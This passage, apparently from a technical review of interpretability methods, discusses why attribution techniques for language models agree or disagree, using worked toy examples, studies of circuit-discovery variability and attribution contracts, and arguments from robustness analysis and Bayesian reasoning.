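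But sampling noise can't explain the correlation of 0.19 between receiver heads and suppression. Both methods run the model over a fixed text without sampling new tokens, so repeating the calculation gives essentially the same scores. Yet their agreement is as low as in the comparisons with resampling. This favours the other part of Bogdan and colleagues' explanation, that the methods measure different quantities.

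The higher correlation for nearby sentences also fits that explanation. When few sentences lie between two others, there is less intermediate text for resampling to rewrite and suppression to hold fixed, so this difference between the methods should affect the scores less. However, nearby sentences also tend to have larger effects, which makes their ranking less sensitive to noise. Either or both of these causes could explain the rise from 0.20 to 0.34.

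### How sentence position can create agreement

Two methods can correlate because both give higher scores to sentences in certain positions. If each method's scores have a correlation of −0.45 with position, so that early sentences tend to score higher, and nothing else connects the methods, the expected correlation between them is (−0.45) × (−0.45), or about 0.20, even though they do not agree about the content of the sentences. If position affected the two methods in opposite directions, it would hide real agreement.

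The distance between two sentences could have the same effect. Suppression and resampling may both give higher scores to close neighbours than to distant sentences. Restricting the comparison to sentences fewer than five apart reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since adjacent sentences could still score higher than sentences four apart.

The positive signs in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces don't rule out a position effect either, because such an effect would recur from trace to trace.

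One possible control is partial correlation, which removes the part that a straight-line relationship with position can explain. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the methods and r₁ₚ and r₂ₚ are their correlations with position, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₚ · r₂ₚ) / √((1 − r₁ₚ²)(1 − r₂ₚ²))

If two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.20 with each other and each has a correlation of −0.3 with position, their partial correlation controlling for position is 0.11 / 0.91, or about 0.12.

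A more direct control would correlate the receiver-head scores from one trace with the resampling scores at the same relative positions in a trace for another problem. Any correlation would come from position or from a structure that most traces share, since the two sets of scores would describe different sentences. If this correlation were also around 0.20, the original figure would be no evidence that the methods identify the same important sentences. For pairs of sentences, the equivalent control is to correlate scores only among pairs that are the same distance apart.

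### Agreement of a method with itself

A method that gives the same scores on every run can still depend on arbitrary settings, such as the replacement text or the number of heads. If a method's rankings differ greatly between equally reasonable settings, its agreement with another method depends on which setting the researcher used.

Some researchers set standards for agreement in advance. *XU-RS* repeats its attributions with different random seeds and reference texts. It requires a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 between the rankings of question sections and an average overlap of at least 0.75 among the top 20 tokens. These standards test only whether the repeated calculations agree, so attributions that meet them can still be wrong.

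Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings much more widely. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would give the same account of how the model works. Such accounts would need to agree if companies used them in technical documentation under the EU's AI Act. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as the earlier one about John giving milk to Mary. Mahale used variants of attribution patching to select circuits from the model's 32,491 edges, the connections between its components. Across runs, Mahale varied the method that scored the edges, the way they were ablated, the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the threshold for including an edge, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then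 turned each circuit into one of nine statements about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on how many components.

Of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. The most effective single restriction, requiring every analyst to use the same measure of success, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59.4%. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

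The circuits themselves also overlapped little. The median pair had a Jaccard overlap of 4%, meaning that of the edges in at least one of the two circuits, 4% were in both. Differences in circuit size explain much of this low overlap, since a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit has a Jaccard overlap of only 0.1%. Mahale's counts of circuits by size imply that about 47% of all pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. The median is therefore weak evidence that different settings find unrelated mechanisms.

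Size also distorts the comparison with chance. As a baseline, Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes and turned them into statements in the same way:

| Statements and pairs compared | Disagreement between discovered circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and number of components, all pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Layers and number of components, circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
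| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones of equal size, so the methods do find some real structure. They look less stable in the first row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component of this model and so always leads to the same statement. Even with the discovered circuits, analysts would disagree about 27% of the time on which layers were responsible. That average includes the largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which always led to the same statement. For the smaller sizes, analysts would disagree 34% to 58% of the time.

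Mahale also checked whether different circuits behaved alike by recording which examples each one got right. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of that agreement was what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. However, the smallest circuits were only 51% accurate, about the same as guessing between two names, and circuits that can barely do the task would have a kappa near zero for that reason alone. The stronger evidence is that kappa never rose above 0.047 at any size, although the most accurate circuits reached 95%.

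More than half of the combinations produced no circuit. One measure of success lost 13 of its 3,960 combinations, while another lost 3,083. A single measure therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining results instead of the planned 25%, and a different mix could change the overall rate. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by the August 2026 version, so it remains unknown how much analysts would disagree about larger models.

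## When methods disagree because they answer different questions

Two methods can give different scores because they estimate the same quantity and at least one is wrong, or because they estimate different quantities and both are right. Researchers use attribution patching to predict the results of exact patching, so attribution patching was wrong when the two methods ranked the effects in a robot-control model in almost unrelated orders. Leave-one-out deletion and Shapley values estimate different quantities, so their scores can differ without either being wrong.

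### Five scores for the same input

Consider a function of two inputs, where 1 means that an input is present and 0 that it is absent:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The function equals 1 if at least one input is present and 0 if neither is, so either input suffices. Suppose both are present, and the baseline is (0, 0). Here are five ways to score x₁:

- Leave-one-out deletion gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0.
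- The gradient with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is 0 at (1, 1).
- For the Shapley value, x₁ adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so the average is 1/2.
- For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α along the path, so the slope is 1 − α and its average is 1/2.
- Restoring x₁ alone from the baseline gives f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1.

The scores for x₂ are the same. Now compare them with the scores for f = x₁x₂, which equals 1 only if both inputs are present:

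| Score for each input | Either input suffices | Both inputs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Restoring one input | 1 | 0 |

Every score in the table is correct. The first row shows whether deleting x₁ would change the output, and the last row shows whether x₁ is enough by itself. The Shapley value divides the credit between the inputs, and with two inputs it is the average of the leave-one-out and restoring scores.

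The matching rows agree because the output of both functions changes linearly with each input when the other is held fixed, so they aren't independent confirmation. This property makes the gradient equal the leave-one-out difference and integrated gradients equal the Shapley value. The function x₁²x₂ lacks this property, but it has the same values as x₁x₂ whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. Its leave-one-out, Shapley and restoring scores are therefore the same as those of x₁x₂, but its gradients are 2 and 1, and its integrated gradients are 2/3 and 1/3. In a language model, the gradient methods also depend on what the model computes for embeddings between those of real words, while deletion does not.

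Other matches between methods also follow from the mathematics. For example, Sarpong and Commey list the conditions under which KernelSHAP gives exactly the Shapley value. One condition is fitting its regression to every possible subset of the features.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ to show how the baseline changes the scores. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ changes along the path. They conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing inputs and a definition of feature absence. Otherwise, they argue, the disagreement reflects the researcher's choices.

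This is good advice for anyone who doesn't know what each method estimates, but it is too strong as a general rule. For any function of the form ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂, restoring x₁ gives a and leave-one-out gives a + c. The difference, c, measures how the inputs interact. It is −1 when either input suffices and 1 when both are needed. Comparing the two scores therefore distinguishes these cases, which the Shapley values alone can't do.

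The definition of absence matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in real data, and each value is equally common. If "absent" means "unknown" instead of "set to zero", the expected output with no information is 1/2. Learning that either input is 1 raises the expected output to 1, and learning the other adds nothing, so each Shapley value is 1/4. This holds for both functions in the table, because they differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Setting one input to zero can distinguish the functions, but only by giving the model inputs it never receives in practice.

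Greater precision reduces a calculation error but not a disagreement between methods that measure different things. Suppose we approximate integrated gradients for the first function by averaging the slope at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each input then scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. The error is detectable because the scores add up to 0.8 while the output changes by 1. With 50 evenly spaced points, each score rises to 0.49. More precision would not move the leave-one-out score from 0 toward 0.5.

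### Sentence types in reasoning traces

The methods that score reasoning traces also favour different kinds of sentence. Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort sentences into eight types by function. Calculations made up about 33% of sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16% and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14%.

Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. Counterfactual importance was higher for planning and uncertainty sentences than for calculations and recalled facts, and the same was true in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Receiver heads attended more to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, although self-checking sentences had low counterfactual importance.

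| Method | What it measures | Text after the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Answers the model gives immediately | The model writes only an answer |
| Counterfactual importance | Answers after further reasoning | The model writes it again |
| Receiver heads | Attention from later sentences | Stays fixed |
| Attention suppression | Predictions of later tokens | Stays fixed |

The difference between direct and total effects can explain why forced answers favour calculations. For example, a model might answer a problem correctly 90% of the time if it has converted a number to decimal, and 10% of the time otherwise. A sentence proposing the conversion might raise the chance of conversion from 20% to 90%. If the model can finish its reasoning, the proposal then raises accuracy from 26% to 82%. If it must answer immediately, accuracy is 10% with or without the proposal, because the model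 hasn't yet converted the number.

The sentence that does the conversion shows the opposite pattern. It raises forced-answer accuracy from 10% to 90%. But suppose that if this sentence were replaced with a different one, the model would still do the conversion later 90% of the time. Accuracy after further reasoning would then be 82% without the original sentence and 90% with it. Bogdan and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier sentences may already determine which calculations the model will do. Their resampling data support this, since resampled calculations changed meaning less often than resampled plans or expressions of uncertainty.

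Self-checking sentences are harder to explain, because an attention weight is neither a direct nor a total effect. Checks may affect the later text but seldom the answer, as when a check confirms an answer the model already has. In the trace about counting digits in page numbers, the model wrote that it would check the hundreds place again "just to be thorough". That sentence raised by 0.43 the probability of a later sentence confirming the count.

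Timing may also explain the disagreement. Self-checking sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the answer may be nearly settled and no sentence can change it much. Receiver-head scores aren't limited by how much the answer can still change. A self-checking sentence may also have little effect because the model would have checked its work a few sentences later anyway.

Part of the contrast between uncertainty and self-checking sentences may depend on how GPT-4o divided similar sentences between the two labels. It labelled "Let me check that" and the sentence about the hundreds place as uncertainty, but "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self-checking. Attention suppression could help by showing whether self-checking sentences strongly affect the model's later predictions, but Bogdan and colleagues did not report suppression scores by sentence type.

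### The attribution contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that researchers specify the question behind a set of scores before they interpret it. The contract has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the number to explain, such as a logit or a probability.
- Conditioning: what the researcher holds fixed.
- Output: the token or passage to explain.
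- Process: how the model generates text, for example one token at a time.
- Eligible features: the parts that can receive a score.

These elements overlap with the target quantity defined earlier, but they don't include the comparison case as a separate element. Conditioning covers some choices of baseline. In the two-input example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is the same as holding x₁ fixed. But conditioning doesn't cover the choice between a zero embedding and a padding token, so two researchers could follow the same contract and still get different scores.

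The contract is especially useful for generated text, where the model's own earlier words can also receive scores. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier text can receive scores, integrated gradients attributes "noir" mostly to the French words before it, which help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive scores, "black" gets most of the credit. A researcher can also ask a third question, which is how much each part of the prompt contributed to the whole French sentence.

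Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating credit given to the model's own earlier words as evidence about the prompt. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and most of the credit goes to the summary it has written so far. The scores only show which text helped predict the next token, so a developer shouldn't conclude from them that the document played no part. To find out which passage of the document contributed to the invented fact, the developer should hold the earlier summary fixed and score only the document.

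To measure how large this effect can be, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B's short answers to 120 questions from a public dataset. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total magnitude of the scores, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, which have no content of their own, and much of that went to the token that marks the start of the text.

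Nguyen then changed one element of the contract at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens:

| Comparison | Spearman correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because the log probability rises whenever the probability does. At any single point, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of its logarithm times the probability. Switching between the two therefore scales every token's score by the same number, so plain gradients would give identical rankings. Integrated gradients averages over a path on which the probability changes, so the two versions weight parts of the path differently.

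Some of the disagreement in the table may still come from error. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts can change abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture any sudden jump in the output that results. If the output jumped from 0 to 1 halfway along the path and was flat everywhere else, integrated gradients would give every token a score of zero.

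In a test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output by a median of 56% with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed along the path, the median fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Nguyen did not report how closely the rankings agree when the contract stays the same and only the number of steps changes, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the contract.

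### Quantities asked for and quantities identified

A precise question may still have no answer in the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a quantity if it rules out every other value. Otherwise, several explanations fit equally well and form what they call an equivalence class. In their analogy, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet can distinguish them.

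In the two-input example, a researcher who knows only that both leave-one-out scores are 0 can't distinguish a function for which either input suffices from one that ignores both inputs and always returns 1. If the researcher knows only that both Shapley values are 1/2, the function might need one input or both. The leave-one-out and restoring scores of x₁ and x₂ together determine the function's values at all four combinations of inputs, apart from a constant added to every value.

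Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often set out to find one quantity but identify another. For example, researchers may call a circuit the key mechanism behind a behaviour when they have identified only the effect of ablating it on the prompts tested.

They also distinguish average effects from claims about a single case. An intervention might raise a model's refusal rate across many harmful prompts, but a developer may want to know what would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that got past its safeguards. They consider such single-case claims largely unverifiable without controlled data when nobody has carried out the intervention. With a language model, unlike a patient in a medical trial, a researcher can run the same prompt again with a chosen activation changed. That answers the question for the edit and prompt tested, but not for others.

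### Patching that removes the conflict

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose not to use activation patching because it would have answered the wrong question. They gave models a few worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and asked them to apply it to new numbers. One example followed a different rule, such as "7 ? 2 = 5" in a set of additions, which suggests subtraction.

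A single corrupted example lowered accuracy on this task by up to 58 percentage points. When it turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time. Early and middle layers contained information about both rules, but a preference for one appeared only in late layers. Jiao and colleagues wanted to find the late attention heads that gave too much weight to the corrupted example.

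Suppose a researcher copies an early head's activation from a run without the corrupted example into a run that includes it. The patch may remove the information about the wrong rule, so later heads no longer have a conflict to resolve. The answer improves, and the early head seems to resolve conflicts even though it only passed on information about them. Jiao and colleagues call such results false positives.

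They instead used logit attribution, which calculates how much each head's output directly adds to each rule's logit. They looked for the heads whose preference for the correct rule fell most when the corrupted example was present. This method leaves the conflict in place but misses heads that affect the logits only through later components.

Jiao and colleagues' objection applies to patching as a measure of total effect. If the question is where a clean activation would restore the correct answer, the early head is a true positive. Path patching could also isolate a head's direct contribution. They base their objection on how the model works and did not run activation patching to count the false positives it would produce.

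In Qwen3-0.6B, ablating the top five identified heads raised accuracy with a corrupted example by about 10% of its previous value, while ablating random heads lowered it slightly. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating five, eight or ten of the identified heads improved accuracy by no more than about 2%. This is fairly weak evidence that these heads are a main cause of the errors in the larger models.

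An older study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun, 2023), found a similar gap between locating information and changing it. It compared the results of causal tracing with attempts to overwrite facts by changing the weights of particular layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt, then restores clean activations to see which ones recover the fact. The layers that causal tracing highlighted were not reliably the best ones to edit. For one of the other kinds of edit the study tried, the tracing results helped predict success, but much less than knowing which layer was edited.

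Causal tracing can be accurate and still be a poor guide to editing, because restoring a fact and replacing it are different interventions.

### An impossibility theorem

One class of attribution methods cannot answer some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

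The theorem shows that someone who uses only such a method's scores to infer how a model behaves near an input can do no better than random guessing. It requires a class of possible models rich enough to include functions with the same scores but different behaviour near that input, which neural networks easily satisfy. It is also a worst-case result, so the scores may still be useful for a particular model. Nguyen mentions that it applies to identifying features that a model wrongly relies on and to finding changes to an input that would produce a better decision.

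A model with a single input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and consider two models:

- Model A equals x, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising beyond the input.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling.

Completeness requires the score to be 1 for both models. Suppose someone uses this score to guess whether a small increase in x would raise the output. If they guess "yes" with probability q, they are right about model A with probability q and about model B with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, as they would if the person guessed without seeing the score. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, linearity extends this argument to models that sum separate functions of many inputs.

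We can answer the question from the gradient at x = 1, which is 1 for model A and −2 for model B, or by running each model on a slightly larger input. The theorem therefore shows that complete and linear scores can lack the information needed for a particular task, not that attribution is impossible.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem more broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable. But integrated gradients meets both conditions, and in the example above every complete method gives the same score. Nguyen points out that integrated gradients is not complete in practice on the mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't cover that case, though the scores could still fail there for other reasons.

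### Investigating a disagreement

The condition that Sarpong and Commey set for an informative disagreement, together with the contract, suggests an order in which to investigate one:

1. Write down each method's target quantity and what stays fixed. For gradient methods, include the path and whether the score is a logit, a probability or a log probability.
2. Change one of these choices at a time until the two methods match as closely as possible, and record how much the disagreement shrinks. For instance, a researcher could compare resampling and attention suppression on their effects on the next sentence before comparing them over a whole trace.
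3. Measure the error in each calculation by repeating it with more rollouts or integration steps. It also helps to try the software on a case with a known answer. Nguyen did this with a linear model, on which the software reproduced the exact scores almost perfectly.
4. If the methods still disagree about the same quantity, measure that quantity directly for a sample of units, including some with low scores. Exact patching can do this for attribution patching.
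5. If the methods can't be made to match, look for an explanation of the model that predicts both sets of scores, and test it on a new intervention. If leave-one-out gives 0 to each of two sentences and restoring either one gives 1, the sentences are probably redundant, and deleting both should change the answer.

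## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Suppose that deletion, integrated gradients and attention suppression all give their highest score to the same sentence. Most researchers would trust that result more than a result from one method alone. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if the result were false.
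3. So the result is probably true.

A researcher can check whether methods agree by comparing their scores. It is harder to check whether that agreement is evidence that the result is true, because methods with the same flaw can agree on a false result. Joshi and colleagues treat consistency between methods and recovery of the truth as separate questions, and suggest that consistency is easier to study.

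### Robust results in biology and psychology

The argument's best-known slogan, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", comes from Levins (1966), *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Levins pointed out that every manageable model of a population contains artificial assumptions, and a conclusion may depend on those instead of on the biology. He recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to similar conclusions, those conclusions are less likely to depend on any one model's assumptions.

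Levins's example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments, and another had a continuous range of them. Both supported the claim, but both assumed that evolution moves towards the best possible population, and neither included genetics. He therefore added a third model with a simple genetic system, which led to the same conclusion. The third model was valuable because it lacked an assumption that the first two shared.

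He also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two models implied that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. In both, however, the number that represented growth also had the unintended effect of making an overcrowded population shrink faster. The models agreed because they shared this effect, and adding predation to the simpler one could reverse its result.

Other fields have versions of this argument. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) traces the practice of using several methods to "triangulate" on one result back to Aristotle. In psychology, Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) describes tests as typically validated by convergence, meaning that independent measures of the same trait should agree. It also requires that measures of different traits not agree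 too closely.

### How much agreement should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much the second premise matters. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

Suppose a researcher gives a sentence a 20% chance of being important, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each attribution method flags 70% of important sentences and 30% of unimportant ones. A flag from one method multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If a second method makes its errors independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 2.33 again.

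Now suppose the second method copies the first method half the time and otherwise gives its own independent result. When the first method has flagged an important sentence, the second also flags it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. For an unimportant sentence, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The second flag multiplies the odds that the sentence is important by only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31.

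| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the sentence is important |
|---|---|---|
| One method flags the sentence | 2.33 | 37% |
| Two independent methods flag it | 5.44 | 58% |
| Two flag it, but the second copies the first half the time | 3.05 | 43% |
| One flags it and the other does not | 1 | 20% |

"Independent" here means that once we know whether a sentence is important, knowing one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's. Across all sentences, the two independent methods still agree more often than chance, because both tend to flag important sentences. But with these error rates, the correlation between their flags is only 0.11. The correlation for the copying pair is 0.55, although its agreement is weaker evidence. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that two methods aren't independent, and correlations of about 0.2, like those measured on reasoning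 traces, don't by themselves show that the methods are uninformative.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the two methods in advance. Suppose instead that someone runs six independent methods and reports that at least two flagged the sentence. This would happen for 99% of important sentences but also for 58% of unimportant ones, so the probability that the sentence is important rises only to 30%. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* mentions a deliberate form of this problem, in which someone picks whichever kind of method supports the claim they want to make.

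Two positive results from one method can be stronger evidence than one positive result from each of two methods. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), consider instruments that are either reliable or give positive results at random. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 20%, two positive results from one instrument would raise it to 64%, while one positive result from each of two instruments would raise it to 56%. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

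This exception rarely helps with attribution, because it applies only when a bad method gives a new random result on each run. A method that favours early sentences will favour them again on the next run, and attention scores for a fixed text don't change between runs.

### When the evidence conflicts

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga raises a different objection in *Rerum Concordia Discors* (2012). Evidence from several methods often conflicts, and an argument about agreement gives no guidance when it does. In the last row of the table, one flag and one non-flag cancel out only because the methods have the same error rates, so that row doesn't answer him in general.

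Suppose the second method is stricter and flags 40% of important sentences and 5% of unimportant ones. If only the first method flags a sentence, the probability that it is important rises from 20% to 27%. If only the stricter method flags it, the probability rises to 46%. Conflicting evidence can therefore be informative, but only to someone who knows the error rates. Nobody knows the error rates of attribution methods on a real language model, because nobody knows which sentences are truly important. Stegenga's objection is serious here because the methods usually agree only weakly.

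Bayes' rule also requires that both results bear on the same claim. If resampling and attention suppression both give a sentence a high score, their agreement supports the broad claim that the sentence influences what follows. The agreement doesn't confirm the size of either effect, because each method measures a different one.

### Robust methods before robust explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn these ideas into two criteria for explanations of AI models. The first, explanatory robustness, requires different methods to agree about the same case. Let X₁(z) and X₂(z) be the explanations that two methods give for a case z, which consists of an input and its output, and let d measure the distance between explanations. Then

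d( X₁(z), X₂(z) ) < ε

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the methods give different kinds of score, the researcher must first convert one into the other. The criterion also requires explanations of very different cases z and z′ to differ, even when they come from different methods:

if z and z′ are far apart, then d( X₁(z), X₂(z′) ) > ε′

The second inequality guards against methods that would agree whatever the model did. Two methods that always rank the first sentence highest would satisfy the first inequality but fail the second. Different cases sometimes have the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version, in which matches between different cases need only be rare.

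Their second criterion, explanation method robustness, requires each method on its own to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. They want researchers to check this before comparing methods, since unreliable methods could agree by chance. They also require the methods to have the same explanatory goal, which rules out comparing an explanation of one prediction with an explanation of the whole model.

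A test that requires similar explanations for similar cases can penalize a correct method. In the earlier example, two sentences both give Tuesday as the meeting day, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing one of them from a long prompt barely changes the input and leaves the output identical, but the correct score for the remaining sentence rises to 0.8. A researcher who applies this test to leave-one-out deletion has to decide whether removing a duplicate counts as a small change.

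Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary for trusting an explanation, but not as proof that it is correct. Their study is conceptual and leaves open how strongly meeting the criteria predicts correctness. They cite cases where explanations failed the criteria and this exposed a problem, such as heatmaps that looked much the same for trained image classifiers and for untrained networks with random weights.

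### A matrix for attribution methods

Campbell and Fiske's matrix is a single table for checking that measurements agree and differ where they should. As Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains, researchers measure at least two distinct traits with at least two methods, such as ratings by parents and by teachers. The table gives the correlation between every pair of measurements, with each measurement's reliability on the diagonal.

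To adapt it to attribution, we can replace the traits with outputs that should depend on different parts of the same text. Suppose a prompt contains the minutes of a meeting, and the model answers one question about the date of the next meeting and another about the budget. Deletion and gradients each score every sentence of the minutes for both answers. The correlations might look like this:

| | Deletion, date | Deletion, budget | Gradients, date | Gradients, budget |
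|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion, date** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Deletion, budget** | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| **Gradients, date** | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.95) | |
| **Gradients, budget** | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | (0.95) |

The two methods' scores correlate at 0.50 for the date and 0.45 for the budget. Comparing one method's scores for the date with the other's scores for the budget gives correlations of only 0.15 and 0.10, so most of the agreement is specific to the answer. If these correlations had also been near 0.5, the agreement would have reflected something common to both answers, such as the position or length of the sentences.

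The 0.60 in the bottom row means that the gradient method's scores for two unrelated answers are more alike than the gradient and deletion scores for the same answer. The gradient scores therefore seem to depend more on the method, or on general features of the text, than on the answer they are meant to explain. A researcher could not see this from the 0.50 and 0.45 alone.

Even a correct method can produce correlated scores for unrelated answers, because an instruction such as "Answer in French" affects every answer and should score high each time. The test therefore compares correlations with one another instead of requiring a fixed value. It works best with outputs that clearly draw on different sentences.

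Bogdan and colleagues use receiver heads to give each sentence the same score regardless of which later passage a researcher wants to explain, so their method can't pass this test. Measuring attention only from that passage's tokens would make the test possible.

### Errors that methods share

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for biases in attribution methods by training models on data with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, two fairly small models that read a whole text at once, to classify the sequences. Neither did better than guessing. Over many sequences, an unbiased method should therefore rank each position as most important equally often.

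None of the six methods did so exactly. Kamp and colleagues measured the bias as a distance from equal frequencies, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, while integrated gradients had 0.11 and 0.16. Some methods also favoured particular words or punctuation marks.

Part of the bias depended on the model. On sequences of unique punctuation marks, the average position bias over the six methods was 0.30 for BERT and 0.06 for ModernBERT. When methods share a position preference on one model, they may correctly reflect that the model responds more strongly to tokens in those positions, or they may share a flaw that this model brings out. Their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

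Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset for position bias, and in four of six for bias towards particular tokens. This suggests treating an outlier with suspicion, but plain gradients were the outlier in five of the six position cases, so those cases are weak evidence about outliers in general.

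One of their own results also shows that siding with the majority is risky, because a method can look unusual when it lacks a bias that most of the others share. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, LIME had the lowest position bias, 0.07, but it was further from the other methods on average than any except plain gradients.

A shared baseline can have a similar effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the same scores in the earlier two-input examples, partly because both compared the input with zero. If the baseline keeps information that the model needs, both methods will miss that information. Leave-one-out deletion, LIME and KernelSHAP can share a different weakness when they all remove pieces of text. If the model responds to the gap itself, all three may give a high score to any piece whose removal leaves a noticeable gap.

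Methods that score training examples can agree because they use the same kind of information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. The comparison covers 35 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models and five datasets. The methods largely cluster by the kind of information they use, and this holds across models and datasets. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a gradient method and one that uses word overlap.

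Even within a cluster, rank correlations were mostly moderate. The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. The test fits a separate weight for each case, and the weight can be negative, so an exactly reversed ranking also counts as predictable. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same cluster. Some gradient methods predicted each other well despite having almost no rank correlation. The study describes this as agreement about relative importance, but those methods may agree on some cases and give opposite orders on others.

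### Which pairs of methods share assumptions

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives a practical account of what makes evidence diverse. A second method adds useful diversity if its result could rule out a rival explanation of the first method's result. Other differences between the methods don't matter. Levins's genetic model fits this account because it ruled out the possibility that his result depended on ignoring genetics.

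For attribution, the labels "black-box", "white-box" and "causal" are a poor guide to diversity, because methods with different labels can share an important assumption.

| Kinds compared | Methods | What could mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box and white-box | Deletion and integrated gradients | An unsuitable way of representing missing text |
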